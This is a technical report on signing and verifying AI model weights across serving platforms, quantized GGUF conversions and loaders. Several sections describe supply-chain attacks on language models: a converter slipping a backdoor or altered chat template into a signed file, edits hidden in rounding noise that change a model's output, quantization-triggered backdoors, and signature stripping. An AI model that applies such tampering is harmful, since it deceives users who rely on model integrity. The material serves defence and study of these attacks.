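When vLLM runs on Kubernetes, it probably makes the same limited checks as on a single machine, none of which involve signatures. It can load a model from a local folder, so a customer could have an init container verify the files first.

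Most of the parts that Red Hat OpenShift AI needs to refuse unsigned models are available, but the customer has to put them together. Red Hat's *Deploying OpenShift AI in a disconnected environment* requires object storage for the platform's models, and a rule for container images can't check files stored there. Red Hat's *Inference serving language models in OCI-compliant model containers* offers ModelCars as an alternative for Red Hat AI Inference Server, a related product. A customer who uses signed ModelCars can install the policy controller and write a rule that trusts Red Hat's key.

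Two undated tickets in Red Hat's issue tracker suggest that the company has given checking models a lower priority than signing them. The ticket for signing ModelCars lists runtime integrity checks as "out of scope". Red Hat's *[Placeholder] ACS Support for LLM Model Signature Validation Early-Preview* proposes adding such checks to the company's cluster security product, but its description is mostly empty and the ticket is unresolved.

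| Platform | Signature check on models by default | What customers can add |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA NIM | No; compares checksums | NVIDIA's manual procedure |
| NVIDIA Triton | No sign of one | A check before the model enters the folder or bucket |
| KServe | No; proposal under review in July 2026 | Their own storage initializer |
| vLLM on Kubernetes | No sign of one | An init container that verifies a local folder |
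| Red Hat OpenShift AI | No sign of one | Image rules for ModelCars; the model validation operator, as a preview |

### How a signed server can load an unsigned model

A company may require signed images throughout its cluster and still run an unsigned model. The example in NVIDIA's *Environment Variables* shows how easily this could happen. It starts a NIM container with a setting, NIM_MODEL_PATH, that points to a Llama model on Hugging Face. In a cluster with an image rule, the same setup would work like this:

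1. The admission controller checks the NIM image and finds NVIDIA's valid signature.
2. The cluster starts the container.
3. The container reads the setting and downloads the model from Hugging Face.
4. The server loads the model and begins to answer requests.

The only signature check happens in step 1, before the model arrives in step 3. If an attacker had replaced the model on Hugging Face, the admission controller would still correctly verify NVIDIA's signature on the image. The same gap exists with KServe's storage initializer and any other signed program that downloads a model after it starts.

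Mikhalev's rule would not close this gap by itself. It tests every model image that a pod attaches, so a pod that attaches none passes. Mikhalev's cluster relies on both the rule and a network with no route to the outside. Until 20 October 2026, the cluster could still reach the outside through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses.

A company that can't cut its cluster off from the internet could allow model servers to connect only to an internal store of verified models. It could also write an admission rule that rejects pods whose visible settings contain a Hugging Face address. This would catch honest mistakes, but a program can also get a download address from a configuration file or its own code, where the admission controller would not detect it. Limiting the network is more reliable because it works wherever the address is stored.

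### Locking the weights until a check succeeds

Every check described so far can be skipped, because the model works just as well without it. Someone can forget a label, exempt a namespace or copy the files to another machine. Another approach is to encrypt the weights and give the key only to a server that has passed the check.

OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads on isolated hardware, released an open standard for this in September 2026, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). It relies on trusted execution environments, in which the hardware isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The hardware can also produce attestation, signed evidence of which software is running inside. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, and Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an article by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, explain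 the procedure:

1. The model's builder encrypts the weights and prepares a manifest that identifies them and lists the approved server software. The builder signs the manifest together with a custodian, who runs the service that holds the key.
2. On the customer's machine, the server starts in the isolated environment and asks the key service for a challenge, a value that it can use only once.
3. The server returns attestation that covers the challenge, the software it is running and a temporary public key.
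4. The key service checks that the evidence is genuine and recent, that nobody has revoked the approval, and that the software is on the approved list.
5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the model's key so that only this server can read it. If anything differs, the service sends no key.

A customer who skips these steps has only encrypted files, which no server can run. The custodian also controls the key service, so the customer's administrator can't switch the check off. The server must renew its permission regularly, and it must stop serving the model and erase the key if the permission lapses.

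WCM mainly protects the builder's property. According to Siddique, it "protects the model from the customer", whereas ordinary model signing protects the customer from altered models. WCM makes the check unavoidable only for the encrypted model. The procedure doesn't stop an administrator or intruder from running an unencrypted model on the same cluster, so a customer who wants to refuse such models needs an admission rule. WCM is also of little use for open-weight models, because anyone can download the unencrypted files. It has an optional link to OMS signatures for customers who want to know who published the encrypted weights.

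The standard is a developer preview, and its public demonstration tests only the decision logic. The key service and the server both run in one ordinary Python program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. When Siddique ran it, the program released the key to approved software but refused after he changed the software's identifier, giving the reason "measurement not in accepted_measurements". The 91-case test suite also uses synthetic certificates and skips the cryptographic check of GPU evidence. OPAQUE says it has run the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds.

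On real hardware, the result would still depend on the approved software and on the chip. If the approved server can export the weights, attestation won't prevent it, and anyone who obtained the decrypted weights that way could run them without a key. Researchers have also shown physical attacks on this type of hardware. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key could use it to sign false evidence that the key service could not distinguish from genuine evidence.

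## Does a signature survive when a model is converted?

A developer's signature does not survive conversion because it no longer matches the changed files, even if the conversion was done honestly and the new copy behaves almost exactly like the original. Many people run converted copies, often made by third parties. Whoever converts a model can sign the new copy, but that signature shows only who made it, not whether it is faithful to the original.

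### What changes in the files

Developers usually publish weights as safetensors files, with separate files for the configuration and tokenizer. To run the model in llama.cpp, somebody has to convert it to GGUF, which packs the weights and tokenizer together. The new file has a different checksum even if every weight keeps its value. Liu and Tsai converted one model with two versions of the same program and got identical weights but different metadata.

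Quantization also changes the weights. A typical 4-bit GGUF format divides them into small blocks, with one scale stored for each block and a whole number from 0 to 15 stored for each weight. The scale and the whole number together give approximately the original weight.

Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, also produces new weights. Some people publish a fine-tune as an adapter, a small add-on file that leaves the original model unchanged. The developer's signature then still matches the original files but doesn't cover the adapter.

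One model can go through several of these changes. mattjoyce's *Antares-1B GGUF* contains nine quantized versions of a security model that Cisco fine-tuned from IBM's Granite 4.0 1B. IBM says it signed all its Granite 4.0 checkpoints, but its signature doesn't match Cisco's files or mattjoyce's.

### Could an outsider repeat the conversion?

If an outsider could repeat a conversion and get exactly the same bytes, this would show that the converter had not slipped in any changes. Programmers already check ordinary software this way, and more than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a Linux system, pass. In October 2026, Liu and Tsai published a study of whether GGUF conversions can be checked the same way.

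They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no GGUF weight file, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. The researchers examined one file from each, reading only its header, and looked for four things that a person would need to rebuild it:

- the full-precision weights that the converter started from
- the version of the quantization software
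- the calibration file, if the converter used one, which tells the software which weights matter most
- the environment in which somebody built the software, such as the compiler and type of processor

They also searched all 198 model cards, the pages that describe the models, for details missing from the files.

| What the publisher provides | Repositories |
|---|---|
| All four items | 0 of 198 |
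| Source weights and any calibration file, counting weights in the original model's repository | 148 of 198 |
| The same, but with full-precision GGUF weights in the publisher's own repository | 111 of 198 |
| A model card that names the llama.cpp release | 19 of 198 |

The zero is due more to the GGUF format than to the publishers. GGUF has no standard field for the build environment, so no file could pass the test on its metadata alone. The 148 repositories in the second row lacked only a record of the software version and environment, which would be easy to add, at least for publishers who use a standard template. Two publishers' templates account for 18 of the 19 cards that name a release. The card for bartowski's *granite-4.2-8b-GGUF*, for example, gives the release as b10603.

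The study measured whether people can rebuild these files, not how many are signed. A GGUF file could pass or fail the test with or without a signature.

### The rebuilding trial

An outsider can also guess the missing details and see whether the checksums match. Liu and Tsai tried this with four repositories from bartowski, who discloses more than most publishers. The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three sizes of Qwen3.5. For each, they rebuilt a 4-bit file (Q4_K_M) and an 8-bit file (Q8_0) and compared the weights tensor by tensor (a tensor is one of the several hundred tables of numbers that make up a model).

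With only the information on the model cards, they could rebuild one of the eight files. Two more details brought this to seven on x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers:

- The recipe lists the format of every tensor. "Q4_K_M" sounds like one format, but the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision than the standard preset does. The model card doesn't mention this, though the GGUF file's header lists the formats.
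- The floating-point contraction setting determines how the compiled software rounds certain calculations.

The table shows how many files of each kind the researchers rebuilt exactly. For the last two columns, they used the recipe and turned contraction off.

| Files | Card alone | x86 | arm64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4-bit | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3.5, 8-bit | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
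| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Total | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The researchers could rebuild none of bartowski's 23 quantized versions of the smallest Qwen3.5 model from the card alone, but they rebuilt all 23 on x86 once they used the recipes. For an IBM Granite model, 263 of 363 tensors matched at first, and all 363 matched after the researchers added the recipe.

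The file that failed on both processors came from an older llama.cpp release, which adapts its quantization code to the processor of the machine that compiles it. The researchers tried six configurations, and the best matched 170 of 339 tensors. Two 8-bit files also failed on arm64, the processor type in Apple's recent computers, because arm64 and x86 store blocks of zeros as different bytes, even though the values are equal.

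The calibration file is harder to replace. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the text linked in the model card, but none of the 186 sets of values exactly matched those in the published file. The typical difference was only about 0.006%, yet using the recomputed file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Publishers therefore have to share the calibration file, not only the text they made it from.

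### Why one compiler setting matters

Quantization software often multiplies two numbers and adds a third. It can round after each step, or it can combine the steps and round once, which is called contraction. Take 1.3 × 1.3 + 0.055, rounded to two significant digits. If the software rounds after each step, 1.69 becomes 1.7, and adding 0.055 gives 1.755, which becomes 1.8. If it rounds once, the exact result, 1.745, becomes 1.7.

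For the common 4-bit formats, the software tries several scales for each block and keeps the one that fits best. If two scales fit almost equally well, a rounding difference can change which one it picks, and therefore the stored weights. In recent llama.cpp releases, the quantization code by default uses floating-point contraction, which can change rounding, on arm64 but not on x86. Two people who quantize the same model on different machines can therefore get different files even if neither tampers with it.

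Liu and Tsai tested four quantized formats on both types of processor. Only the 8-bit format gave the same bytes on both with the default settings, but all four did with contraction turned off. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with contraction off and 10.744 with the default, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A proposal to turn contraction off in llama.cpp's quantization code was still open in September 2026.

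Accepting files that are almost identical could let an attacker hide changes among the harmless differences. Liu and Tsai estimate that in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 2 million small edits could pass as normal variation between machines. They also edited the stored numbers for a single word so that a model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their statistical tests detected the edits, though an exact comparison would have.

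### The converter signs its own copy

Anyone who publishes a quantized model can sign it with the existing model-signing tool. This would protect users if somebody took over a trusted publisher's Hugging Face account or altered a file on a mirror. Users would still need to know which signer identity to expect, which could be a problem when a publisher is known only by a Hugging Face user name.

But a dishonest converter could insert a backdoor and sign the result. The converter could also leave the weights alone and tamper with the chat template, the pattern that turns a conversation into text for the model. GGUF files contain this template alongside the weights, and Liu and Tsai cite two studies that used it to create backdoors.

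NVIDIA and Red Hat already sign their copies of some other developers' models. There is no evidence that the popular third-party publishers of GGUF files do the same, although they would probably benefit most from signing, since no developer's signature covers their files.

### The converter signs a record of the conversion

A converter can also sign a statement of how it made the file. CoSAI calls this a provenance claim and distinguishes it from an integrity claim, which only ties a signer to a file's checksum. Liu and Tsai propose a version for quantized models:

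1. The converter signs a manifest with the checksum of the source weights, the recipe, the calibration file, the software environment, and other components such as the tokenizer and chat template.
2. Independent volunteers or companies repeat the conversion from these inputs.
3. They compare their result with the published file and post a signed report to a public log.
4. Users check the reports, so they don't have to repeat the conversion themselves.

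Without steps 2 and 3, users must trust the converter. If at least one honest person repeats the conversion and gets the same bytes, the quantization step was faithful to the stated inputs. But the converter chooses those inputs, usually a full-precision GGUF file that it made itself rather than the files that the developer signed. Somebody also has to repeat that earlier conversion to connect the copy to the developer's signature. Liu and Tsai did this for one Qwen model and got an exact match.

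Rebuilding also can't detect a source model that was malicious from the start. Liu and Tsai cite *Mind the Gap*, an attack that makes a full-precision model misbehave only after somebody quantizes it. Faithfully rebuilding the quantized file from that model would reproduce the malicious file exactly.

Checking a random sample of the file would not save much work. If an attacker has altered $m$ of a model's $N$ blocks and a checker rebuilds $k$ of them, the chance of catching the attack is

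$$P = 1 - \binom{N-m}{k} \bigg/ \binom{N}{k} \le \frac{km}{N}$$

A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks of the size that Liu and Tsai use. If 100 blocks are altered, the checker has to rebuild about 800,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the altered ones. If only one is altered, the checker has to rebuild 95% of the file for the same chance. In either case, the checker would normally have to download all the source weights to confirm that they match the signed checksum.

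Tools for recording how a model was converted are at an early stage. Liu and Tsai describe ggufpacker, an open-source program that packages the inputs of a quantization and publishes evidence that different machines produced the same bytes. It can't provide that evidence for most 4-bit files made before its author found the contraction fix. In September 2025, CoSAI said the model-signing library aimed to support signed provenance in future releases. Sharif's draft standard would record checksums for the source, the quantized file and the software, but it doesn't require the calibration file.

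When a converter has left no record, a statistical comparison can suggest where a model came from. Bin Adil and Aamir read 149 MB of a 4.4 GB quantized model and compared the sampled weights with those of two possible parents. The similarity was 0.998 for the true parent and 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. This comparison could expose a file unrelated to the model it is named after, but it would not detect a small backdoor, because at 4 bits it can't reliably distinguish a plain copy from a light fine-tune.

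### The developer signs official quantized versions

A developer can also do the conversion and sign the result. The signature then shows that the developer released this exact file, so users don't have to trust anybody else. NVIDIA already does this with its Nemotron models in the NGC Catalog. The example in NVIDIA's announcement is also a converted model, a pruned version of its DashCamNet in the ONNX format. (Pruning removes parts of a model to make it smaller.)

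IBM has most of what it needs to do the same for Granite. IBM's *gguf*, the repository for its conversion software, describes an automated process that converts selected Granite models to GGUF, quantizes them, tests them and uploads them to Hugging Face. Each language model can have up to 15 versions. IBM also lists the llama.cpp release that worked for many of the models and gives compiler settings for building the software by hand, but these settings don't turn contraction off.

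The description of the conversion software does not mention signing, either during conversion or when the software sends GGUF models to Ollama and Docker Hub, so the copies on those two sites are probably unsigned. The page for IBM's *granite-4.0-h-tiny-GGUF* refers readers to the original model's card and gives no instructions for checking a signature. It is unclear whether any of IBM's GGUF repositories contain a model.sig file.

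IBM could probably add signing without much trouble, because the process runs as a GitHub workflow, which can prove its identity to Sigstore. But IBM's current instructions for checking a signature require the complete folder, so they would not suit these repositories, where most people download only one of the quantized versions. IBM could sign each version separately, as NVIDIA does, or tell users how to check a single file against the manifest.

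Alibaba's Qwen team also publishes official GGUF files, including one for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct that *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) cites. It is unclear whether Qwen or other large developers sign their GGUF files.

An official signature does not guarantee that the file works. *Broken on Arrival* (Liu and Tsai) tested 327 GGUF files and found official ones with defects that gave no warning. Official versions also don't replace third-party ones. IBM includes Granite 4.2 8B in its own conversion process, but bartowski also offers quantized copies.

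| Remedy | What a successful check shows | Who offers it now |
|---|---|---|
| The converter signs the copy | This converter released the file | NVIDIA and Red Hat, for some other developers' models |
| The converter signs a record, and others repeat the conversion | The file follows from the stated inputs | ggufpacker, for files built with the contraction fix |
| The developer signs its own quantized versions | The developer released the file | NVIDIA, in the NGC Catalog; unclear for IBM and Qwen |

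Users who can't get any of these can download a signed original, check its signature, and quantize it themselves with llama.cpp or Ollama. They have to download the full-size model, which is inconvenient for one person with a laptop. A company could convert the model once, sign the result with its own key, and distribute that copy to all its machines.

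## Why can loaders not simply check every model by default?

A loader that refused unsigned models would reject almost everything people download, but if it accepted them, an attacker could bypass the check by deleting a model's signature. To avoid both problems, the loader needs a list of which publishers sign their models and who signs for them, and no such public list seems to exist. Partial downloads, hashing time and offline machines also cause trouble, but these are mostly ordinary engineering problems.

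### Missing signatures

Suppose people load models a million times in a day, and 10,000 of those loads (1%) are of models from publishers who sign. The 1% is invented and probably too high. In 10 of those 10,000 loads, an attacker has altered the model. The attacker can't forge the publisher's signature, but can leave the old model.sig in place, where it no longer matches the model, or delete it, which is called signature stripping.

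| Loader's rule | Unaltered models refused | Attacks stopped if the old signature stays | Attacks stopped if the attacker deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every model without a valid signature | 990,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Refuse invalid signatures, accept unsigned models | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Refuse invalid signatures, and unsigned models from publishers known to sign | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The middle rule stops only careless attackers. Adding a warning for unsigned models would hardly improve it, because users would soon stop reading the warnings. If every attacker stripped the signature, the loader would print 990,010 warnings a day, and only 10 of them would be about an attack.

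Waiting for more publishers to sign won't make the strict rule practical soon. Even if every model that had ever reached Hugging Face's weekly top 200 were signed, the rule would still refuse about half of all downloads, based on download records up to August 2025.

The last rule is the most promising, although it does nothing for the other 990,000 loads. It also needs a careful definition of "known to sign". IBM says it signs its Granite 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face, but it may not sign its older models or GGUF conversions, so applying the rule to everything under IBM's name could block legitimate models. If the rule covered only repositories that already have a signature, it would miss a fake "Granite 5" uploaded by someone who had taken over IBM's account. IBM could solve this by publishing a start date for signing and a list of exceptions. The loader would then require a signature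 on every new repository that isn't on the list.

The loader also has to treat a failed download of model.sig as a missing signature. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the network could block that one file and get the loader to accept altered weights.

### The expected signer

An attacker can also replace the publisher's signature with a valid one from the attacker's own account. To detect this, the loader has to check the signature against the expected signer for that repository. Someone who runs IBM's verification command by hand can copy the expected account from IBM's website, but a program that calls `from_pretrained` usually supplies only the model's name, which doesn't tell the loader which signer to expect.

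The loader could get the expected signer from a list the hub keeps, a rule the user sets, or its record of earlier downloads.

With a hub list, the publisher enters its signer identity in the hub's settings, and the loader fetches that identity along with the model. This works on the first download and takes no effort from users. For trusted publishing, Hugging Face already stores which automated workflow may upload to a repository. Sigstore can issue certificates that name a GitHub workflow, so Hugging Face could work out the expected signer for those repositories from existing settings.

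The hub list fails when an attacker can edit it. An intruder at the hub could change the model, the signature and the list together, and so could a thief with full control of the publisher's account. SLSA's *Build*, part of a set of guidelines for securing software supply chains, recommends protecting expectations like those in the list from changes by a single attacker, for example by requiring two people to approve each change. Two-person approval would help against the thief but not against an intruder who controls the hub. The loader's developers could include in each release a copy of the list that an intruder at the hub couldn't edit, but the copy would be out of date whenever a publisher changed its signer.

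With a user rule, a company could require every model from IBM's Granite team to be signed by Granite.Preview@ibm.com, with the account verified by IBM's login service. This is the safest option if somebody writes the rule correctly, because an attacker at the hub can't change it. But most individual users would never write one. And if IBM changed its signing account, every such rule would reject IBM's new models until its owner updated it.

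A rule can also be too broad. In an example for container images, Kyverno's *image validating policy* identifies the expected signer with a pattern that matches any workflow in any GitHub repository. Anybody can create such a workflow, so a company that copied the pattern without narrowing it would accept anyone's signature from a GitHub workflow.

A loader could store the signer it sees on the first download and flag any later version that has a different signer or none. SLSA calls this "trust on first use". It needs no list of expected signers, and it detects when a signature has been removed after the first download. But if the first copy comes from an attacker, the loader records the attacker as the expected signer.

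Remembering signers also works less well for models than for ordinary software. A program usually gets updates under the same name, while developers often publish a new model in a new repository, which the loader has no record of. Remembering signers by publisher would work better than remembering them by repository. Test servers and containers often start with an empty disk, so every download there is treated as a first download unless the company shares one record of signers among its machines.

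Another weakness is that a model's signer can change for legitimate reasons. SLSA's *verifying artifacts*, an earlier draft of the guidelines, compares approving such a change to approving a changed fingerprint in SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Many people would probably approve the new signer without investigating, especially if they need the model and it won't load otherwise.

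The three methods work better together. The loader could use the hub's list by default, let a company's own rules override it, and check the list for changes against the signers it has saved. An intruder who replaced IBM's entry would fool new users, but loaders that had saved IBM's earlier signer would flag the change, and some of their users would probably report it.

### Partial downloads and edited files

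People often download only some of a model's files. CoSAI notes that the separate checksums in a manifest allow partial checks, but the software also has to support such checks. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.1.0 of the model-signing library added an option, `--ignore_unsigned_files`, to tolerate files that the manifest doesn't list. The release notes up to version 1.1.1 mention no matching option for listed files that the user never downloaded.

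The README causes a different problem because people edit it often. If the manifest covers it, even fixing a typo invalidates the signature, and the publisher has to sign again. With Sigstore, that means another login or workflow run and another log entry. If the publisher uploads the new README and the new signature in separate commits, anyone who downloads between the two gets a model that fails the check. Uploading both in one commit avoids this.

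The manifest covers the README by default, but the publisher can also leave it out. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* uses README.md as its example of a file to ignore, and describes ignored files as those that don't affect the model's behavior or that the publisher won't distribute. Since version 1.1.0, the signature records which files the signer ignored, and the verifying software can skip them automatically.

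Each way of relaxing the check has a cost:

| Relaxed rule | Problem it solves | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| The signer leaves out the README | Edits no longer break the signature | An attacker can change the instructions or license |
| The verifier ignores files that aren't in the manifest | Users can keep notes or other extra files in the folder | The loader may open a file that an attacker added |
| The verifier skips files that the user didn't request | Partial downloads pass | An attacker may have deleted a file that the loader needs |
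| The verifier follows symbolic links | Models in a shared cache pass | A link may lead to a file outside the model's folder |

Extra files are the most dangerous of these. Suppose a publisher signs a model whose weights are only in the pickle format, and an attacker adds a safetensors file with altered weights. With `--ignore_unsigned_files`, the check succeeds because all the signed files are intact. Transformers loads safetensors by default when both formats are present, so it loads the attacker's file. A loader can prevent this by opening only files that are in the manifest and match it, which would also make unsigned notes and pictures in the folder harmless.

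The loader has to distinguish missing files it never requested from those it requested and couldn't get. It can safely skip an unused copy of the weights. But if the manifest lists a chat template and the hub replies that no such file exists, the loader should refuse to load the model instead of using a default template.

Hugging Face's cache normally fills a model's folder with symbolic links, which are small files that point to other files. The model-signing library raises an error for any link unless the user allows links, so its default settings would probably reject an ordinary cached model. A loader could allow only links that lead to Hugging Face's storage folder.

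A signature file that the hub adds later can also invalidate the developer's signature. In *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures*, Bean (2025, posting as ralphbean) proposed leaving files with certain names, such as those ending in .sig, out of the signature by default. In April 2026 the project put the proposal on hold until Maruseac could suggest a general rule for exclusions. Such a rule would help loaders that check models by default, because without it every publisher could choose different exceptions.

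### How long does hashing take?

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. To check it, the software has to read and hash all of it. The Sigstore project expects hashing to be the slowest part of both signing and verifying.

Estimates of hashing speed differ. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that a CPU would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each, one after another, which is 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing an 8.6 GB model takes up to 26 seconds, depending on the algorithm, or 0.33 GB per second in the slowest case.

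Let $S$ be the size of the model, $r$ the speed at which the disk delivers data, and $h$ the hashing speed. A loader that checks the whole model and then reads it again to load it takes

$$T_{\text{two passes}} = \frac{S}{\min(r,h)} + \frac{S}{r}$$

If a loader hashes the data while loading it, only the first of these two terms applies. The table is based on a fast solid-state disk that reads 5 GB per second, so loading 140 GB without a check takes 28 seconds.

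| Hashing speed | Check, then load | Check while loading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 GB/s, the slowest case | 7.5 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1.4 GB/s, the lower CPU estimate | 128 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 11.2 GB/s, eight cores at 1.4 GB/s each | 56 seconds | 28 seconds |

With eight cores, the disk is the bottleneck, so checking a model while loading it adds almost no time. The model-signing library can already hash several files in parallel, and publishers usually split a model of this size into many files. For a very large single file, the publisher can instead list a checksum for each 1 GB piece, which makes the signature file longer.

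A loader that checks a model while loading it reads part of the file before the check can show whether the whole file is intact. The loader should not run the model, or any code from the file, until the check is complete. This is easier with safetensors than with pickle, because reading a pickle file can run code.

Checking a model during the download adds even less time. At one gigabit per second, 140 GB takes about 19 minutes to download. Even the slowest hashing speed in the table is more than twice as fast, so the software can hash the data as it arrives. Time is therefore a weak reason not to check every download, but a better reason not to check every load, especially for companies that start and stop many model servers a day on busy machines.

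### Hashing on the graphics processor

Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which can do thousands of small calculations at once. Gan and Ghodsi built a prototype, Sentry, that hashes the weights there. It also suits systems that copy weights from storage directly into GPU memory, which a check on the CPU would force to take a detour. To verify a model, Sentry works like this:

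1. It loads the weights into GPU memory.
2. It divides them into blocks of 8,192 bytes, and each GPU thread hashes one block.
3. It combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree.
4. It compares the final hash with the one that the publisher signed, and verifies the signature.

Ordinary file hashing is sequential because each step needs the previous step's result. In a Merkle tree, the blocks are independent, so the GPU can hash many of them at once.

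PyTorch scatters a model's layers across GPU memory, which complicates step 2. Gan and Ghodsi tried copying the layers into one continuous area before hashing, hashing each layer separately, and hashing the pieces in place. The last method was usually the fastest and needed little extra memory. For GPT2-XL, an 8.6 GB language model, it needed an extra 54 MB, while copying needed an extra 8.6 GB.

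Hashing the pieces in place was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing them on the CPU. The highest figure is for GPT2-XL with SHA3, a hashing algorithm that is slow on ordinary processors. OMS tools use SHA-256 by default, and many CPUs have special instructions for it. With SHA-256, the speedup was at most 30 times on the workstation GPU used for most of the tests, and 52 times on an A100, a data center GPU.

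Even these figures probably overstate the benefit for a loader. The CPU in the comparison hashed the model sequentially, while the model-signing library can use several cores. The speedups also cover only hashing, not the whole loading process. If the disk delivers 5 GB per second, reading a 140 GB model takes 28 seconds however fast the GPU hashes it. The largest model tested was GPT2-XL, and Sentry runs only on NVIDIA GPUs.

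Sentry also couldn't verify weights against today's model.sig files. It hashes the weights in memory and combines the blocks in its own way, so the result differs from the file checksums in an ordinary OMS manifest. Publishers would have to sign Sentry's hash as well, and that hash would no longer match if a loader changed the precision of the weights on the way to the GPU. The configuration, tokenizer and any pickle files would still need a check on the CPU, because malicious code in a pickle file would run before the weights reached the GPU.

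Spoczynski and Melara, of Intel, designed a similar system for larger models. If a model doesn't fit in GPU memory, the GPU hashes it in chunks, freeing the memory after each one, and then combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. Several GPUs can also share the work. The system uses SYCL, a programming standard that isn't tied to one maker's chips, but the researchers optimized it for Intel's GPUs and list support for NVIDIA and AMD as future work.

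Spoczynski and Melara say that the time to verify a 100 GB model falls from minutes to seconds. This is plausible, since they put the connection between main memory and the GPU at 32 GB per second, and moving 140 GB at that speed takes at least 4.4 seconds. They also claim less than a millisecond of delay per gigabyte, but that can't include the transfer, which takes about 31 milliseconds per gigabyte.

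The paper's main security argument for hashing on the GPU is that an attacker could alter the weights after a CPU check, on their way to the GPU. Hashing and running the model on the same chip would prevent this. But the paper's example code for PyTorch reads the model file, has the GPU hash it, and then opens the file again to load it into the CPU's memory. An attacker who replaced the file between the two reads would get past the check. The design also depends on future Intel hardware to prove that nobody tampered with the check. For most loaders, hashing on several CPU cores while the data arrives would be simpler, and it would work with existing signatures.

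### Offline machines, expired certificates and other formats

A machine without internet access can still check a Sigstore signature. The publisher supplies the certificate and the proof of the log entry with the model, so the loader doesn't have to contact the log. But the loader still needs Sigstore's own public keys, which the software normally downloads. These keys can change, so somebody has to bring updated ones to the offline machine, as they already do with the models.

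Some companies run a private copy of Sigstore, and a loader set up only for the public service would reject their signatures. Since version 1.1.0, the model-signing library accepts a configuration file with the addresses and keys of a private service. The administrator must obtain those keys safely. SUSE warns in its instructions for private Sigstore services that an unsafe download could leave the checking software with compromised data.

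A default check would have to handle several sources of trust. IBM signs through the public Sigstore service, NVIDIA uses its own certificate, and a company may add a private signing service of its own. The loader should accept each source only for certain publishers. Otherwise, whoever controlled the company's private service could issue a certificate for Granite.Preview@ibm.com, and the loader would accept a fake Granite model signed with it.

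Sigstore certificates expire quickly, but a signature remains usable because the log shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid. An ordinary certificate may last for years, but without a trusted timestamp the loader can't tell whether a signature was made before or after the certificate expired. If the loader refuses all expired certificates, models will stop loading when their certificates expire, but if it accepts them, a thief with an old key can keep signing. Publishers who use ordinary certificates should add a timestamp from an independent service. A bare key, which OMS also allows, has no expiry date.

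Theft is harder to deal with, because the loader needs a current list of incidents. If somebody broke into IBM's signing account on 1 March, IBM would want loaders to reject signatures made from that day until it regained control. But an offline loader has only its latest copy of the list, and an attacker could block an online loader from getting a new one. The loader could accept a list up to, say, 30 days old and then start warning. Attackers could use stolen accounts during that time, but if the loader refused every model whenever a server was down, people would probably switch off the check.

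Publishers may also use different signature formats. CoSAI describes several alternatives to OMS, including the Notary Project's signatures for container images and two general formats for signed data, PKCS#7 and COSE. It suggests software that translates between formats so that organizations with different tools can work together. A loader could start by checking only OMS signatures and label others "not checked".

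Even a single format brings compatibility problems. Version 1.0.1 of the model-signing library restored support for experimental signatures that were already in production, and it deliberately reproduces the old version's bugs so that those signatures still pass verification. The same release fixed a much worse fault in version 1.0, whose command-line tool could report that verification had passed when it had failed. A loader that relied on that command could have accepted altered models. Developers of a default check should therefore keep testing it with deliberately altered models.

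### From a status message to refusal

A loader could introduce the check gradually, first showing a status, then warning, and finally refusing to load the model. A publisher is "known to sign" if it has promised to sign certain repositories and has said who will sign them.

| What the loader finds | Show a status | Warn | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid signature from the expected signer | Loads; names the signer | Loads | Loads |
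| Missing or invalid signature, or the wrong signer, from a publisher known to sign | Loads; shows the problem | Loads with a warning | Refuses |
| No signature, from any other publisher | Loads; shows "unsigned" | Loads | Loads |
| Valid signature, from any other publisher | Loads; shows "signer not confirmed" | Loads | Loads |
| Invalid signature, from any other publisher | Loads; shows the problem | Loads with a warning | Loads with a warning |

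In the first stage, the hub and the loader would both check the signature and show the result, because the hub's check doesn't cover changes made after it. This stage would protect few people, but the developers would learn how often legitimate models fail the check.

That failure rate determines whether warnings are useful. In the example of a million loads a day, 10,000 are from publishers who sign and 10 are attacks. If 1% of the unaltered signed models fail because of an edited README or a missing file, the loader prints about 110 warnings a day, and one in 11 is about an attack. That is far better than one in 99,001, but 100 users would still see a false alarm each day. If the developers reduced harmless failures to 0.1%, half of the warnings would be about real attacks.

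Once harmless failures were rare, the loader could start refusing models, beginning with those from one or two publishers. NVIDIA has made the broadest promise to sign models, but only for its NGC Catalog, so NVIDIA would suit a tool that downloads from there. For Hugging Face, IBM's newer Granite models are the obvious candidates, but IBM would have to stop calling its signatures experimental before a loader could safely refuse models that lack one.

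Users would also need a way to load a refused model, since some refusals will be mistakes. Each exception should apply to only one version of one model. A general switch to turn off the check would be more convenient, but people would copy it from forum posts into their programs and leave it there, and the loader would then again accept models whose signatures had been stripped.

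## What would lead publishers, hubs and users to adopt signing?

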